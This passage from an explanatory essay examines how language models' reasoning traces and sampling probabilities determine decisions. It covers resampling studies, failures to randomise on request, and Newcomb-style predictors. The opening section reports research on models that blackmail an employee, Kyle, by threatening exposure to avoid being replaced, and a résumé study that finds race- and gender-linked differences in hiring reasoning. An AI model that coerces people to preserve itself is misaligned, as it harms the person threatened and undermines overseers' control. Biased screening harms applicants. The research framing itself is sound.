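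Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes with probabilities near one half, a divergence of that size is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten exposure, mattered more. The researchers conclude that the blackmail came from noticing the leverage and planning to use it, and that the sentences about survival were mostly rationalisation. They call this suggestive because a motive could affect the network's internal computation without depending on any sentence in the text.

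Choosing only traces that ended in blackmail also limits what the study can show about *q*(*t*). Among runs with a given ending, steps that made that ending more likely are overrepresented, so *q* tends to rise. In the invented example, the average of *q* after the first sentence is 0.80 across all runs but 0.91 among those that end in one box. The study shows how runs that ended in blackmail got there, but dividing *p*(1 − *p*) among the steps would require a sample of all runs.

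The researchers also tried inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This matters for the method because *q*(*t*) describes continuations of text the model would plausibly write, and a sentence that doesn't fit may have little effect on what the model writes next. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) likewise found that models usually recovered from inserted errors and nonsense, though less well when these came early. It used only problems that every model had solved, so the results are weak evidence about close choices.

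### The résumé study

In a second study, Macar and colleagues reran many more traces than in the blackmail study, but reran each one less intensively. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to offer an interview. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and selected eight prompts whose answers varied. The model answered "yes" to these 46.3% of the time on average, which isn't its typical rate because of how the prompts were selected.

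For each résumé and each of four versions of the candidate's name, the researchers generated 500 traces and reran each trace once from every sentence. One rerun provides almost no information about *q* at a single point, so they grouped similar sentences from different traces and averaged the change in the probability of "yes" after each group. Calling the candidate overqualified made "yes" less likely, and mentioning skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often did too. Traces with the final sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a refusal 99% of the time, but that sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already settled the matter.

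These traces were not selected by how they ended, as the blackmail traces were, so they come closer to showing how the randomness in a choice divides among its steps. The model was also more likely to write some sentences when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, an influence that no single trace would reveal. These differences correlated modestly (*r* = 0.25) with the sentences' effects on the decision.

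### Does the distribution decide?

Macar and colleagues argue from such results that a single trace is fundamentally inadequate for interpreting a reasoning model. One pass through a network is deterministic, so a researcher can follow it from start to finish. But a reasoning model also computes by sampling, and a trace records only one of the paths it could have taken. If a sentence caused the blackmail, blackmail would have been less likely without it. Testing this requires runs without the sentence, which a single trace doesn't contain.

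A single trace can end in an answer the model doesn't usually give. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, restarted greedy solutions to competition problems from many intermediate points. Taking the most common answer among the restarts was often more accurate than keeping the original answer, by up to 13 percentage points on one set of problems.

The argument is convincing about how to explain a decision, but it doesn't establish that the distribution makes the decision. Researchers may need the whole distribution to explain why a run ended in blackmail, even if that run made the choice. Similarly, doctors need a trial with many patients to learn whether a drug cured one of them, even though the recovery happened in that one patient.

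The formula for the squared jumps gives some support to the view that the individual run makes the decision. When *p* is close to 0 or 1, the distribution for the prompt nearly fixes the action. At *p* = 0.463, the average in the résumé study, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. The distribution then leaves the action about as open as it can be, and the sentences drawn in each run settle it. Someone who holds that the distribution decides can reply that a drawn sentence matters only because of what the network makes likely after it, which is also a fact about probabilities. Reruns can't show which description is right, because both predict the same values of *q*(*t*).

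If the run makes the decision, it may do so gradually rather than at any one point. In another of Macar and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 reasoning traces that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied longer and longer portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a large jump at any sentence.

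## Whether a language model chooses its own probabilities

If the model had chosen its *p* of 0.8, the distribution would be a decision, even if the model also settles on an action during each run. Decision theorists have worked out what it takes to choose to act at random, and several research groups have tested whether language models can do it.

### Why randomising rarely pays

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, discusses a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. Stopping wastes time and wears the brakes, but driving through risks a fine. In one version, stopping costs 1.1 units, a fine costs 20 and the chance that a police officer is watching is 0.1, so skipping the sign costs 2 units on average. If the driver lets a random device decide, and the device picks "skip" with probability *r*, the expected cost is

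1.1 × (1 − *r*) + 2 × *r* = 1.1 + 0.9*r*

This is lowest when *r* = 0, which means always stopping.

The same reasoning applies to any set of options. The expected value of a random choice is the average of the options' expected values, weighted by the probability of choosing each, so it can't exceed the expected value of the best option. This is the Bayesian argument that an agent who assigns a probability to everything uncertain and maximises expected value never does better by randomising than by taking the best single action. If two actions tie, any mixture of them has the same expected value, so the agent may randomise between them but doesn't have to.

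In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) treats the probability *q* that the opaque box contains the million as fixed, so taking only that box with probability *p* is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000. A *p* of 0.8 is worth $800 less than always taking both boxes. The argument assumes that deciding to randomise does not change the circumstances the agent faces, which would be false for some predictors.

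Icard accepts two exceptions. In one, an agent may run out of time to think when the best option it has found involves randomising. For example, a footballer taking a penalty can't work out which way the goalkeeper will dive. Picking a side at random guarantees an even chance of sending the ball away from the goalkeeper, though more thought might have produced a better plan.

The other exception is limited memory. Suppose the driver will meet 35 stop signs, and the wear compounds so that stopping *K* times costs 1.1^*K*. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember the earlier signs can't follow this plan. For them, always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs about 70, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs only 27.4 on average, because it gets them close to the right number of skips without counting.

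Icard's other example of limited memory is a machine with two internal states that has to guess which of two coins is being tossed. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The best deterministic machine switches its guess at the first tails and never switches back. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time, and after 500 it does little better than chance. If the machine instead has a 3% chance of switching back at each later heads, it is right at least 77% of the time from a few dozen tosses onward.

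A language model that answers every question in a new conversation is in much the same position as the forgetful driver. It can't count how often it has already taken an action, so if a user needs it to take that action in 10% of conversations, it would have to randomise. The ability to choose its own probabilities would therefore be useful.

### Choosing to be uncertain

According to Zollman's *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (2020), an agent adopts a mixed strategy only if it prefers to be less certain of its own action than it could be. The agent doesn't need a coin or a die, since it could ask a friend to choose. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. Someone who hasn't thought about tomorrow's lunch doesn't know what she will order, yet she hasn't chosen to leave the matter open.

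Zollman raises a worry about agents who do prefer a mixture. Suppose an agent strictly prefers flipping a coin to taking action A, and the coin selects A. The agent now considers its situation worse than before the flip and would like to flip again. In one of Zollman's examples, a father can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, and he flips a coin to give the children equal chances. Once the coin lands, one child has no chance, so the father seems to have the same reason to flip as before.

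This can't happen to an agent who randomises only between tied options. It also needn't happen when the agent flips a coin to keep an opponent guessing, because the agent can be content with either result. But Zollman points out that the agent's own uncertainty has no value in that case. The agent would be just as happy knowing exactly what it would do, provided it could still surprise the opponent.

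The operator usually sets the temperature and the model can't change it, which suggests that sampler noise doesn't meet this definition. However, the sampler can leave an action open only if the network's scores allow it. If "one" scores 14 higher than "two", sampling at *T* = 1 picks "two" about once in 1.2 million draws. A model could therefore make its action practically certain at ordinary settings. If the scores differ by only 1.39, as in the single-token version of the running example, the model leaves the choice partly to the sampler, much as a person might leave a choice to a friend.

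Researchers can easily test whether a model can set its own probabilities deliberately by requesting a particular probability and checking whether the model's choices match it. Success wouldn't prove that the model prefers to set them, which is hard to establish. But if a model can't produce an 80/20 split on request, it probably didn't choose one unprompted.

### What models do when asked for a probability

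Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, starting afresh each time. The models answered "0" nearly every time when the stated probability of "1" was 49%, and switched to "1" just above 50%. This pattern held even against strong word preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" when asked to choose them equally often, but it never chose "sun" when the requested probability was 49%.

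Language models can understand a request to sample from a distribution and still fail to carry it out. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A every time. Swapping the two probabilities moved its answers to B. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested more complicated distributions, and ten of eleven models failed every test when each number came from a separate call.

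Foster ran the most controlled version, with three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. There was no opponent and no prize. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99%, and twelve versions of each prompt that varied the letters and their order. The models reasoned before answering. In some runs they also had a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and they could decide whether and how to use it.

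The table shows how often each model chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, and its average error in percentage points across all nine probabilities.

| Model | Less likely letter, no tool | Less likely letter, with tool | Error, no tool | Error, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 18.6% | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.6% | 18.5% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 17.5% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
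| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 17.3% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 17.4% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2% | 17.4% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

A model that followed the instructions perfectly would choose the less likely letter 17.3% of the time. Because the samples are finite, it would still have an average error of about 2.5 points in the tests given to the commercial models and 1.3 in those given to the others. With the tool, then, all six models did about as well as possible. Without it, their errors were close to the 15.4-point average that would come from always choosing the more likely letter and splitting evenly when the probabilities were equal.

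Reasoning made at least one model worse at this. Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Some models tried to imagine a random draw. About 65% of Gemma 4's replies reported the result of an imagined draw, but when the probabilities were unequal, it never chose the less likely letter.

### Why temperature doesn't fix it

Jang and colleagues found that raising the temperature often cannot fix a model's overly predictable choices, because the scores are too far apart. In some of their tests, the gap between GPT-4o's top two scores exceeded 14. By the odds formula, turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 16.5, but the interface allows a maximum of 2. At that maximum, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

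A higher temperature also makes choices more even whether the instruction asks for 1% or 33%. In Foster's temperature sweep, which used immediate answers, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 increased the share of Qwen3.8's answers that went to the less likely letter from 1.6% to 19.8%, slightly more than the correct 17.3%. Yet the model's average error was still 9.5 points, because the added randomness didn't match the probabilities in the instructions. At *T* = 1, for example, it chose a letter about 18% of the time when the instruction gave that letter a probability of 1%, but only about 12% of the time when the instruction said 10%.

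Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter at temperatures up to 1.5. At *T* = 2, it gave so many invalid replies that Foster dropped the setting. When Nemotron answered immediately, it instead favoured the letter whose probability the instruction stated first, choosing it 56% of the time even when that probability was 1%.

The large gaps between scores come partly from training. Jang and colleagues compared three small models with versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the requested and observed probabilities. The average error was about 0.2 for each original model and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the instruction-trained versions. The original models weren't reliable either, and there were exceptions in both directions. The instruction-trained Llama model came within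 0.02 of a 70/30 split, but that may have been luck, because it missed an even split by 0.41.

### Letting a model see its past choices

The forgetful driver's difficulty is a lack of memory, so a record of past choices might help. In another of Foster's experiments, each model made ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities, and the prompt listed its earlier choices.

When instructed to split their choices evenly, five of the six models now chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. They did this by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw one choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce that split in about 12. When the instruction gave the named letter a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48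 sequences, compared with about 12 for independent draws. Nemotron and the commercial models continued to choose the likelier letter almost every time when the probabilities were unequal.

Yang and Zhang saw similar behaviour within single replies. When they asked for two answers at once, with a 49% probability of "1", the first answer was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". This may help to explain a more favourable result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), where samples from larger models sometimes matched a target distribution more closely than those from a true random sampler. A match that is consistently too close to be random suggests that each answer depends on the earlier ones.

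Filling a quota is reasonable when only the total matters, as it does for the driver with a good memory who stops at 32 signs and skips three. It is a poor method when each choice needs to be unpredictable. It also doesn't let the model choose the probability of a single decision. In Gemma 4's sequences, the earlier choices largely determined each new one.

### Working out the right mix and then picking one action

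So far, the instructions supplied the probabilities. In other experiments, models had to work out for themselves that a mixture was appropriate.

In a genetics problem from Yang and Zhang, a fragment of genetic material matches genes A and B equally well, and earlier fragments have matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times. The model has to assign the fragment to one gene so that the final results reflect the true activity of both. All five models they tested correctly calculated that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they answered B almost every time.

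Foster's main experiment used a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Here is one set of payoffs, with Row's prize first in each cell:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $400, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

No pair of definite actions is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone, both players randomise. Column must play Left with a probability *c* that makes Row's two actions equally good:

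400*c* + 100(1 − *c*) = 100*c* + 200(1 − *c*), so *c* = 1/4

The same calculation with Column's prizes shows that Row must play Top half the time. That calculation doesn't use Row's largest prize, so raising it from $400 to $800 leaves Row's probability of Top at one half, though it lowers Column's probability of Left to 1/8.

The models didn't play this way. With Row's largest prize at $800 or its equivalent, all six chose Top in at least 95% of replies, as did 96% of human subjects in an earlier experiment. Foster then read a random sample of the models' reasoning. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly, then justified a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

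This isn't necessarily an error. The prompt described a single game against a stranger. If the stranger plays the equilibrium mixture, both actions are equally good, so under the Bayesian argument the model can pick either. The results with stated probabilities are harder to defend on these grounds, because the model was explicitly instructed to randomise. The same goes for the genetics problem, where accuracy depends on the proportions over many separate answers.

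When Foster offered the random-number tool in this game, Gemma 4 used it in a way that fits the Bayesian argument fairly well. When Row's largest prize is twice the base amount, the game is symmetrical and neither action looks better, and Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of those decisions. When the prize was four or eight times the base amount, it did so in only 7%. An agent that randomised only when its options seemed tied would behave in much the same way, although an opponent could easily exploit it.

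### When 50% means certainty

In the symmetrical game, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row without the tool. Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so the model played Top exactly half the time, which matches the equilibrium rate. For any one prompt, though, its probability of playing Top appeared to be 0 or 1.

A pooled figure can therefore conceal the action distribution for each prompt. If *m* is the average probability across several equally common prompts, and *p*ᵢ is the probability for prompt *i*, then

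*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The first term on the right measures the randomness left once the prompt is fixed, and the second measures the differences between prompts. For Gemma 4, *m*(1 − *m*) was 0.25, and all of it came from the second term. Similarly, a model could one-box on eight of ten wordings of Newcomb's problem and two-box on the other two, even if it gave its answer to each wording with probability 1.

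An evaluator can separate the two by repeating each prompt and counting how often pairs of replies agree. If a model gives one of two replies to a prompt with probability *p*, the expected rate of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.68 for the running example. Gemma 4's replies to the same prompt agreed 100% of the time.

Pooling over time can mislead in the same way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of a model play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, with a prompt that gave the 50/50 equilibrium and the history of play. Under greedy decoding, copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails, both showing the same side each round, as did copies of Qwen2.5-72B. Each player showed heads half the time, so a measure based on overall frequencies put them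 at equilibrium, even though the player who needed a match won all 50 rounds.

### A split that no run chose

Some splits survive these checks. Without the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 played Column 360 times in the game with the $400 prize or its equivalent at other stakes. It chose Right in 80.6% of replies and Left in 19.4%, near the equilibrium of 75% and 25%. Replies to the same prompt agreed 69% of the time, as they would if the probability of Left were 0.194 for every version of the prompt. Each prompt therefore seems to have a real action distribution, very close to the eight-to-two split in the running example.

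Foster read 20 of Haiku's replies as Column, ten that chose Left and ten that chose Right, from games with the two larger prizes. All 20 worked on the equilibrium mixture, and 17 stated Haiku's own part of it correctly, but none used it to randomise. The replies that chose Right generally did so because Right had the larger weight in the equilibrium. Those that chose Left treated the two actions as tied and picked the one with higher joint earnings. Each run had a reason for a definite action, and the 80/20 split came from how often each reason determined the choice.

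Zollman describes a result by the game theorist John Harsanyi that has a similar structure. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a small private bonus for playing heads, which varies from game to game. The bonus determines each player's best action. The opponent can't see the bonus, so they can only assign probabilities to that player's actions. As the bonuses shrink, those probabilities approach the equilibrium mixture. The players appear to randomise, although each of them knows what to do in every game.

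The sampled reasoning in Haiku's runs plays much the same role as the private bonus. It leads each run to one action, while someone who hasn't read it can only give Left a probability of about 0.19. The comparison isn't exact, because Harsanyi's players receive their bonuses before they choose, whereas the sampler produces the reasoning during the choice. But it shows how a stable probability can arise without anyone choosing it.

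With the tool, by contrast, Haiku requested a random number in all 360 of the same decisions and chose Left in 28.3% of them. It could have named an action itself, but it left the choice to a number it hadn't yet seen. That comes close to meeting Zollman's definition, although the prompt's mention of the tool may have encouraged Haiku to use it. There was also little sign of models trying to flip again. Foster allowed up to four numbers per decision, but across both tasks only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron ever received more than one, in 30 and 17 of their 12,960 decisions.

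Probabilities that a model didn't choose can still be stable enough for others to exploit. Foster simulated an opponent that learned from half of a model's replies to each prompt and then played against the other half. When the model didn't have the tool, the opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. A predictor could exploit a *p* of 0.8 in Newcomb's problem in the same way. The 0.8 would be a fact about the model at those settings, but the model probably wouldn't have decided on it unless its reasoning had called for a random draw.

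## What a Newcomb predictor reads: the probabilities, the draw or another draw

Suppose a predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box before each of the ten draws in the running example, in which the model takes one box eight times and both boxes twice. A predictor who knows only that *p* is 0.8, and bets on the likelier action, fills the box all ten times. A predictor who foresees each draw fills it eight times and leaves it empty for the two draws in which the model takes both boxes. A predictor who runs a separate copy of the model before each draw also fills it about eight times, but not necessarily for the eight draws in which the model takes one box.

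Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this kind of dependence with a function. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box when the model takes one box with probability *p*. The model takes the opaque box whatever it does, so it gets the million whenever the box is full. It gets the extra $1,000 only when it takes both. Therefore

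expected payoff = $1,000,000 × *F*(*p*) + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

The predictor is right when a full box meets a one-box draw or an empty box meets a two-box draw. If the forecast is independent of the draw once *p* is fixed, this happens with probability

accuracy = *p* × *F*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*(*p*))

The payoff formula holds even when the forecast and the draw are not independent. The accuracy formula doesn't.

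### Nozick's rule against randomising

In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin. An agent who randomises this way earns $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, or $200 at *p* = 0.8. An agent who decides to take one box earns $1,000,000, so the best *p* is 1. If an empty box counts as predicting that the agent will take both boxes, the predictor's accuracy against a randomiser is 1 − *p*, or 0.2 in the running example.

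It isn't obvious whether this rule covers a language model sampled at a temperature above zero. If the model reasons its way to a definite action in each run, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Foster's games, nothing in the run looks like a conscious decision to randomise. But a model that requests a random number from a tool and acts on the result clearly does randomise consciously. The rule could therefore treat two models with the same *p* of 0.8 differently.

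A broader reading would cover any model whose action depends on the sampler, which seems too broad. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so without truncation every such model has a *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Under this reading, the predictor would leave the box empty even at *p* = 0.999999. The operator could still win the million by switching to greedy decoding, but no change to the network could win it at a positive temperature.

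A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Cheating Omega*, an online essay about randomising in Newcomb's problem. One commenter suggested that Omega, a common name for the predictor, should leave the opaque box empty unless the agent takes only that box with probability 1. Another replied that no agent can guarantee that, since it might die before choosing, and the first commenter lowered the requirement to 99.95%.

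The reference page *Newcomb's Problem* raises a different objection, that the rule makes the payoff depend on how an agent decides as well as on what it does. The page suggests assuming instead that the predictor can foresee coin flips.

### One fresh draw

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed another way to deal with coin flips in a 2005 blog post. In the version that Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, describes, a predictor who expects one box with probability *p* puts the million in the box with the same probability. So *F*(*p*) = *p*, and

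expected payoff = $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Each percentage point added to *p* is worth $9,990, so the best *p* is 1. The running example, with *p* = 0.8, earns $800,200. The predictor's accuracy is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 in that example and, as Neal notes, can be as low as one half. A reader of the blog objected that a coin flip would defeat the predictor. Aaronson replied that the predictor doesn't need to be right every time, because it can set the payoff using only the probabilities.

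Such a predictor could compute *p* and then use its own random device to fill the box with that probability. Or it could run a copy of the model once, with new random numbers, and fill the box if the copy takes one box. The second predictor never computes *p*, but nobody could tell the two apart by looking at the boxes. The first method is easy if the model answers in a single token, because the network's scores give *p* directly. If the model reasons first, *p* is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts, so running a copy is much more practical.

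### Knowing the seed

A predictor might copy more than the network and the prompt. Neal points out that a predictor could easily duplicate the state of an artificial agent, because digital computers are designed to allow exact copying. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human brain. If the agent's environment is artificial too, the predictor can run the duplicate on a faster computer and learn the choice before the original makes it. Neal adds that the standard problem is about humans, and that the right choice for an AI might be different.

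For a language model, the state to be copied includes the seed, because a copy with a new seed only provides a fresh draw.

A choice can be predictable in this way even if it seems random to the agent. In one of Neal's examples, a person decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They are unlikely to know the answer before they do the sum, but a detailed enough simulation of their thoughts would get the same result. Similarly, a model that can't see its seed may be unable to predict its own draw, but a predictor that runs the same model with the same seed would get the same draw.

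The predictor who knows the seed fills the box exactly when the coming draw is to one-box. This happens with probability *p*, so the average payoff is the same as when the predictor uses a fresh draw. It is still $800,200 at *p* = 0.8 and highest at *p* = 1. But the predictor who knows the seed is always right, while one using a fresh draw is right with probability 0.68 at *p* = 0.8. The table shows how often each combination occurs at *p* = 0.8.

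| Model's action and opaque box | Payoff | Fresh draw | Known seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | $1,000,000 | 64% | 80% |
| One box, empty | $0 | 16% | 0% |
| Two boxes, full | $1,001,000 | 16% | 0% |
| Two boxes, empty | $1,000 | 4% | 20% |

The averages agree because the payoff is the sum of the amounts from the two boxes, so its average depends only on how often the opaque box is full and how often the model takes the transparent one. It doesn't matter whether the full boxes go to the runs that take one box. Average winnings therefore can't show whether the predictor foresaw each draw or consulted a different one. Individual results can, because the model only ever ends up with $0 or $1,001,000 if the predictor consulted a different draw.

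The two predictors also differ in how much an action reveals about the box. If the predictor knows the seed, the box is empty whenever the model draws two-boxing. If the predictor used a fresh draw, the box is full 80% of the time whichever action the model takes, so an agent that already knows its *p* learns nothing about the box from its own action. Evidential decision theory can therefore treat the two predictors differently, even though the average payoff is the same with both.

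### Betting on the likelier action

*Cheating Omega* proposes using randomness that no predictor can foresee. The agent flips a quantum coin twice, takes both boxes if it lands tails both times, and otherwise takes one, so its *p* is 0.75. The essay stresses that an ordinary computer algorithm wouldn't work, because a good enough predictor could reproduce a pseudo-random sequence. Most language models are sampled with such an algorithm, so they would need different hardware to follow the plan.

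The essay argues that a predictor who can't foresee the flips should bet on the likelier action and fill the box. Two flips are then worth $1,000,250 on average, which is $250 more than always taking one box. In general, if the predictor fills the box whenever *p* is at least one half, the expected payoff is

- $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) if *p* ≥ ½
- $1,000 × (1 − *p*) if *p* < ½

The best *p* is exactly one half, which earns $1,000,500, compared with $1,000,200 in the running example. (If the predictor leaves the box empty in a tie, the agent can get as close to $1,000,500 as it likes without reaching it.) But at *p* = 0.49 the agent earns only $510.

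This predictor's accuracy is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, or 0.8 in the running example. Neal mentions that when *p* is observable, a forecast can instead be counted as correct if it names the more likely action. By that standard the predictor is never wrong, although at *p* = ½ half of the draws differ from its forecast.

Several replies to the essay questioned the predictor's rule. One pointed to Nozick's note, and another suggested that the predictor remove a share of the money equal to the probability of taking both boxes, so that at *p* = 0.8 the box always contains $800,000. The essay's author objected that the predictor may only fill the box or leave it empty. Aaronson's predictor follows that restriction and gives the same average payout of $800,200. A quantum coin can therefore stop a predictor from foreseeing the draw, but whether the agent benefits depends on how the predictor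 uses the probabilities.

Such predictors also complicate the usual calculation in favour of one-boxing. Neal imagines a population in which half the agents have *p* = 0.8 and half have *p* = 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time, both for agents who end up taking one box and for those who end up taking two. That is well above the 50.05% at which evidential theory normally starts to favour one box.

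But an agent who knows that its own *p* is 0.8 can work out that the box is full. It then knows that the forecast will be right if the agent takes one box and wrong if it takes both. The overall accuracy is still 80%, but the agent can no longer use that figure to work out what either action would earn, just as the philosophy student couldn't use the predictor's record.

### Majority votes

A predictor could also run several copies of the model and go with the majority. Neal works this out for three copies. All three take one box with probability *p*³, and exactly two do with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so

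*F*(*p*) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For the running example this is 0.896. The expected payoff is $896,200 and the accuracy is about 0.74.

The highest payoff occurs where a small reduction in *p* would gain as much from the transparent box as it would lose from the opaque one:

$1,000,000 × 6*p*(1 − *p*) = $1,000

The solution is *p* = 0.999833, which earns $1,000,000.08. A little randomness helps because the box is emptied only if at least two of the three copies take both boxes. When *p* is close to 1, this is far less likely than the real run taking both boxes, which would earn an extra $1,000. Neal admits that eight cents is underwhelming, but it shows that randomising can beat certainty. At the same *p*, an agent who can't tell whether it is the real participant or a simulation also has no reason to prefer either action.

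Neal considers only agents who randomise deliberately, and declines to say what an agent should do if its runs differ because of chance distractions in its reasoning. Most language models are closer to the second case. The payoffs are the same in both cases, though, because the formula holds whenever the runs are independent and share the same *p*.

More copies make randomising more profitable. With 2*m* + 1 copies, the best *p* is the solution above one half of

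(2*m* + 1) × C(2*m*, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^*m* = 1/1,000

where C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. With 11 copies the best *p* is about 0.946, which earns about $1,000,045. With 101 copies it is about 0.703, which earns about $1,000,287. At *p* = 0.75, a majority of 101 copies would take both boxes only about once in 30 million forecasts, so the two quantum flips already earn about $1,000,250, as they would against a predictor who knew *p* exactly.

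A single fresh draw and the bet on the likelier action are therefore the extreme cases of one method, with the number of copies varying between them. With one copy, *F*(*p*) equals *p*. As the number of copies grows, *F*(*p*) approaches 0 for any *p* below one half and 1 for any *p* above it.

Cooper and colleagues show that a predictor using a fixed number of independent draws can reproduce *F* exactly only if *F* is a polynomial formed by assigning a probability of filling the box to each possible number of one-box draws. In one of their examples, adapted here to Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows the majority of three simulations with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise, which gives *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. They also show that simulations can approximate any continuous *F* as closely as desired.

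The rule of betting on the likelier action isn't continuous, because *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. However many draws the predictor takes, it will sometimes misjudge a model whose *p* is close enough to one half. The predictor would need *p* itself to follow the rule perfectly. It could read *p* from the scores of a model that answers in one token, but for a model that reasons first it would usually have to use a majority vote over many draws.

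### Noisy readers

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a learning agent on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, and forecasts one box with probability

*F*(*p*) = *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

This would happen if the predictor ran one fresh copy with probability 2α − 1 and otherwise guessed by tossing a fair coin. Cooper and colleagues use the same construction for a predictor with 75% accuracy, which simulates the agent half the time and guesses the other half.

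With the standard prizes, the expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

The expected payoff is linear in *p*, so the best *p* is 1 when α is above 0.5005 and 0 when α is below it. Aryal and colleagues used prizes of $10 and $1, which move the threshold to 0.55, and their agent took one box above that level and two below it. At exactly 0.55, every *p* has the same expected payoff.

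The predictor's accuracy equals α only for agents that don't randomise. For other agents it is

½ + ½(2α − 1)(2*p* − 1)²

With α = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, the predictor is right only 64% of the time. Even the perfect predictor, with α = 1, only forecasts one box as often as the agent chooses it. It is therefore the same as Aaronson's predictor, and in the running example it is right 68% of the time.

The noise could also affect a forecast of the draw itself. Suppose a predictor knows the seed, works out what the model will do, and then reverses its forecast with probability 1 − α. It fills the box with probability *p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − α), which is the same *F*(*p*) as before. At α = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, both noisy predictors pay $740,200 on average. But the predictor with the seed is right 90% of the time, whatever *p* is and whichever action the model takes. Newcomb's problem usually specifies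 a predictor of this kind, since the predictor's accuracy *R* is supposed to apply to each action separately. So 90% accuracy with agents that never randomise doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy with a sampled language model.

The table compares all these predictors. Its last two columns are for the running example.

| Predictor | *F*(*p*) | Best *p* | Best average payoff | Payoff at *p* = 0.8 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.8 |
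|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises conscious randomising | 0 if the agent randomises | 1 | $1,000,000 | $200 | 0.20 |
| Uses one fresh draw | *p* | 1 | $1,000,000 | $800,200 | 0.68 |
| Knows the seed | *p* | 1 | $1,000,000 | $800,200 | 1 |
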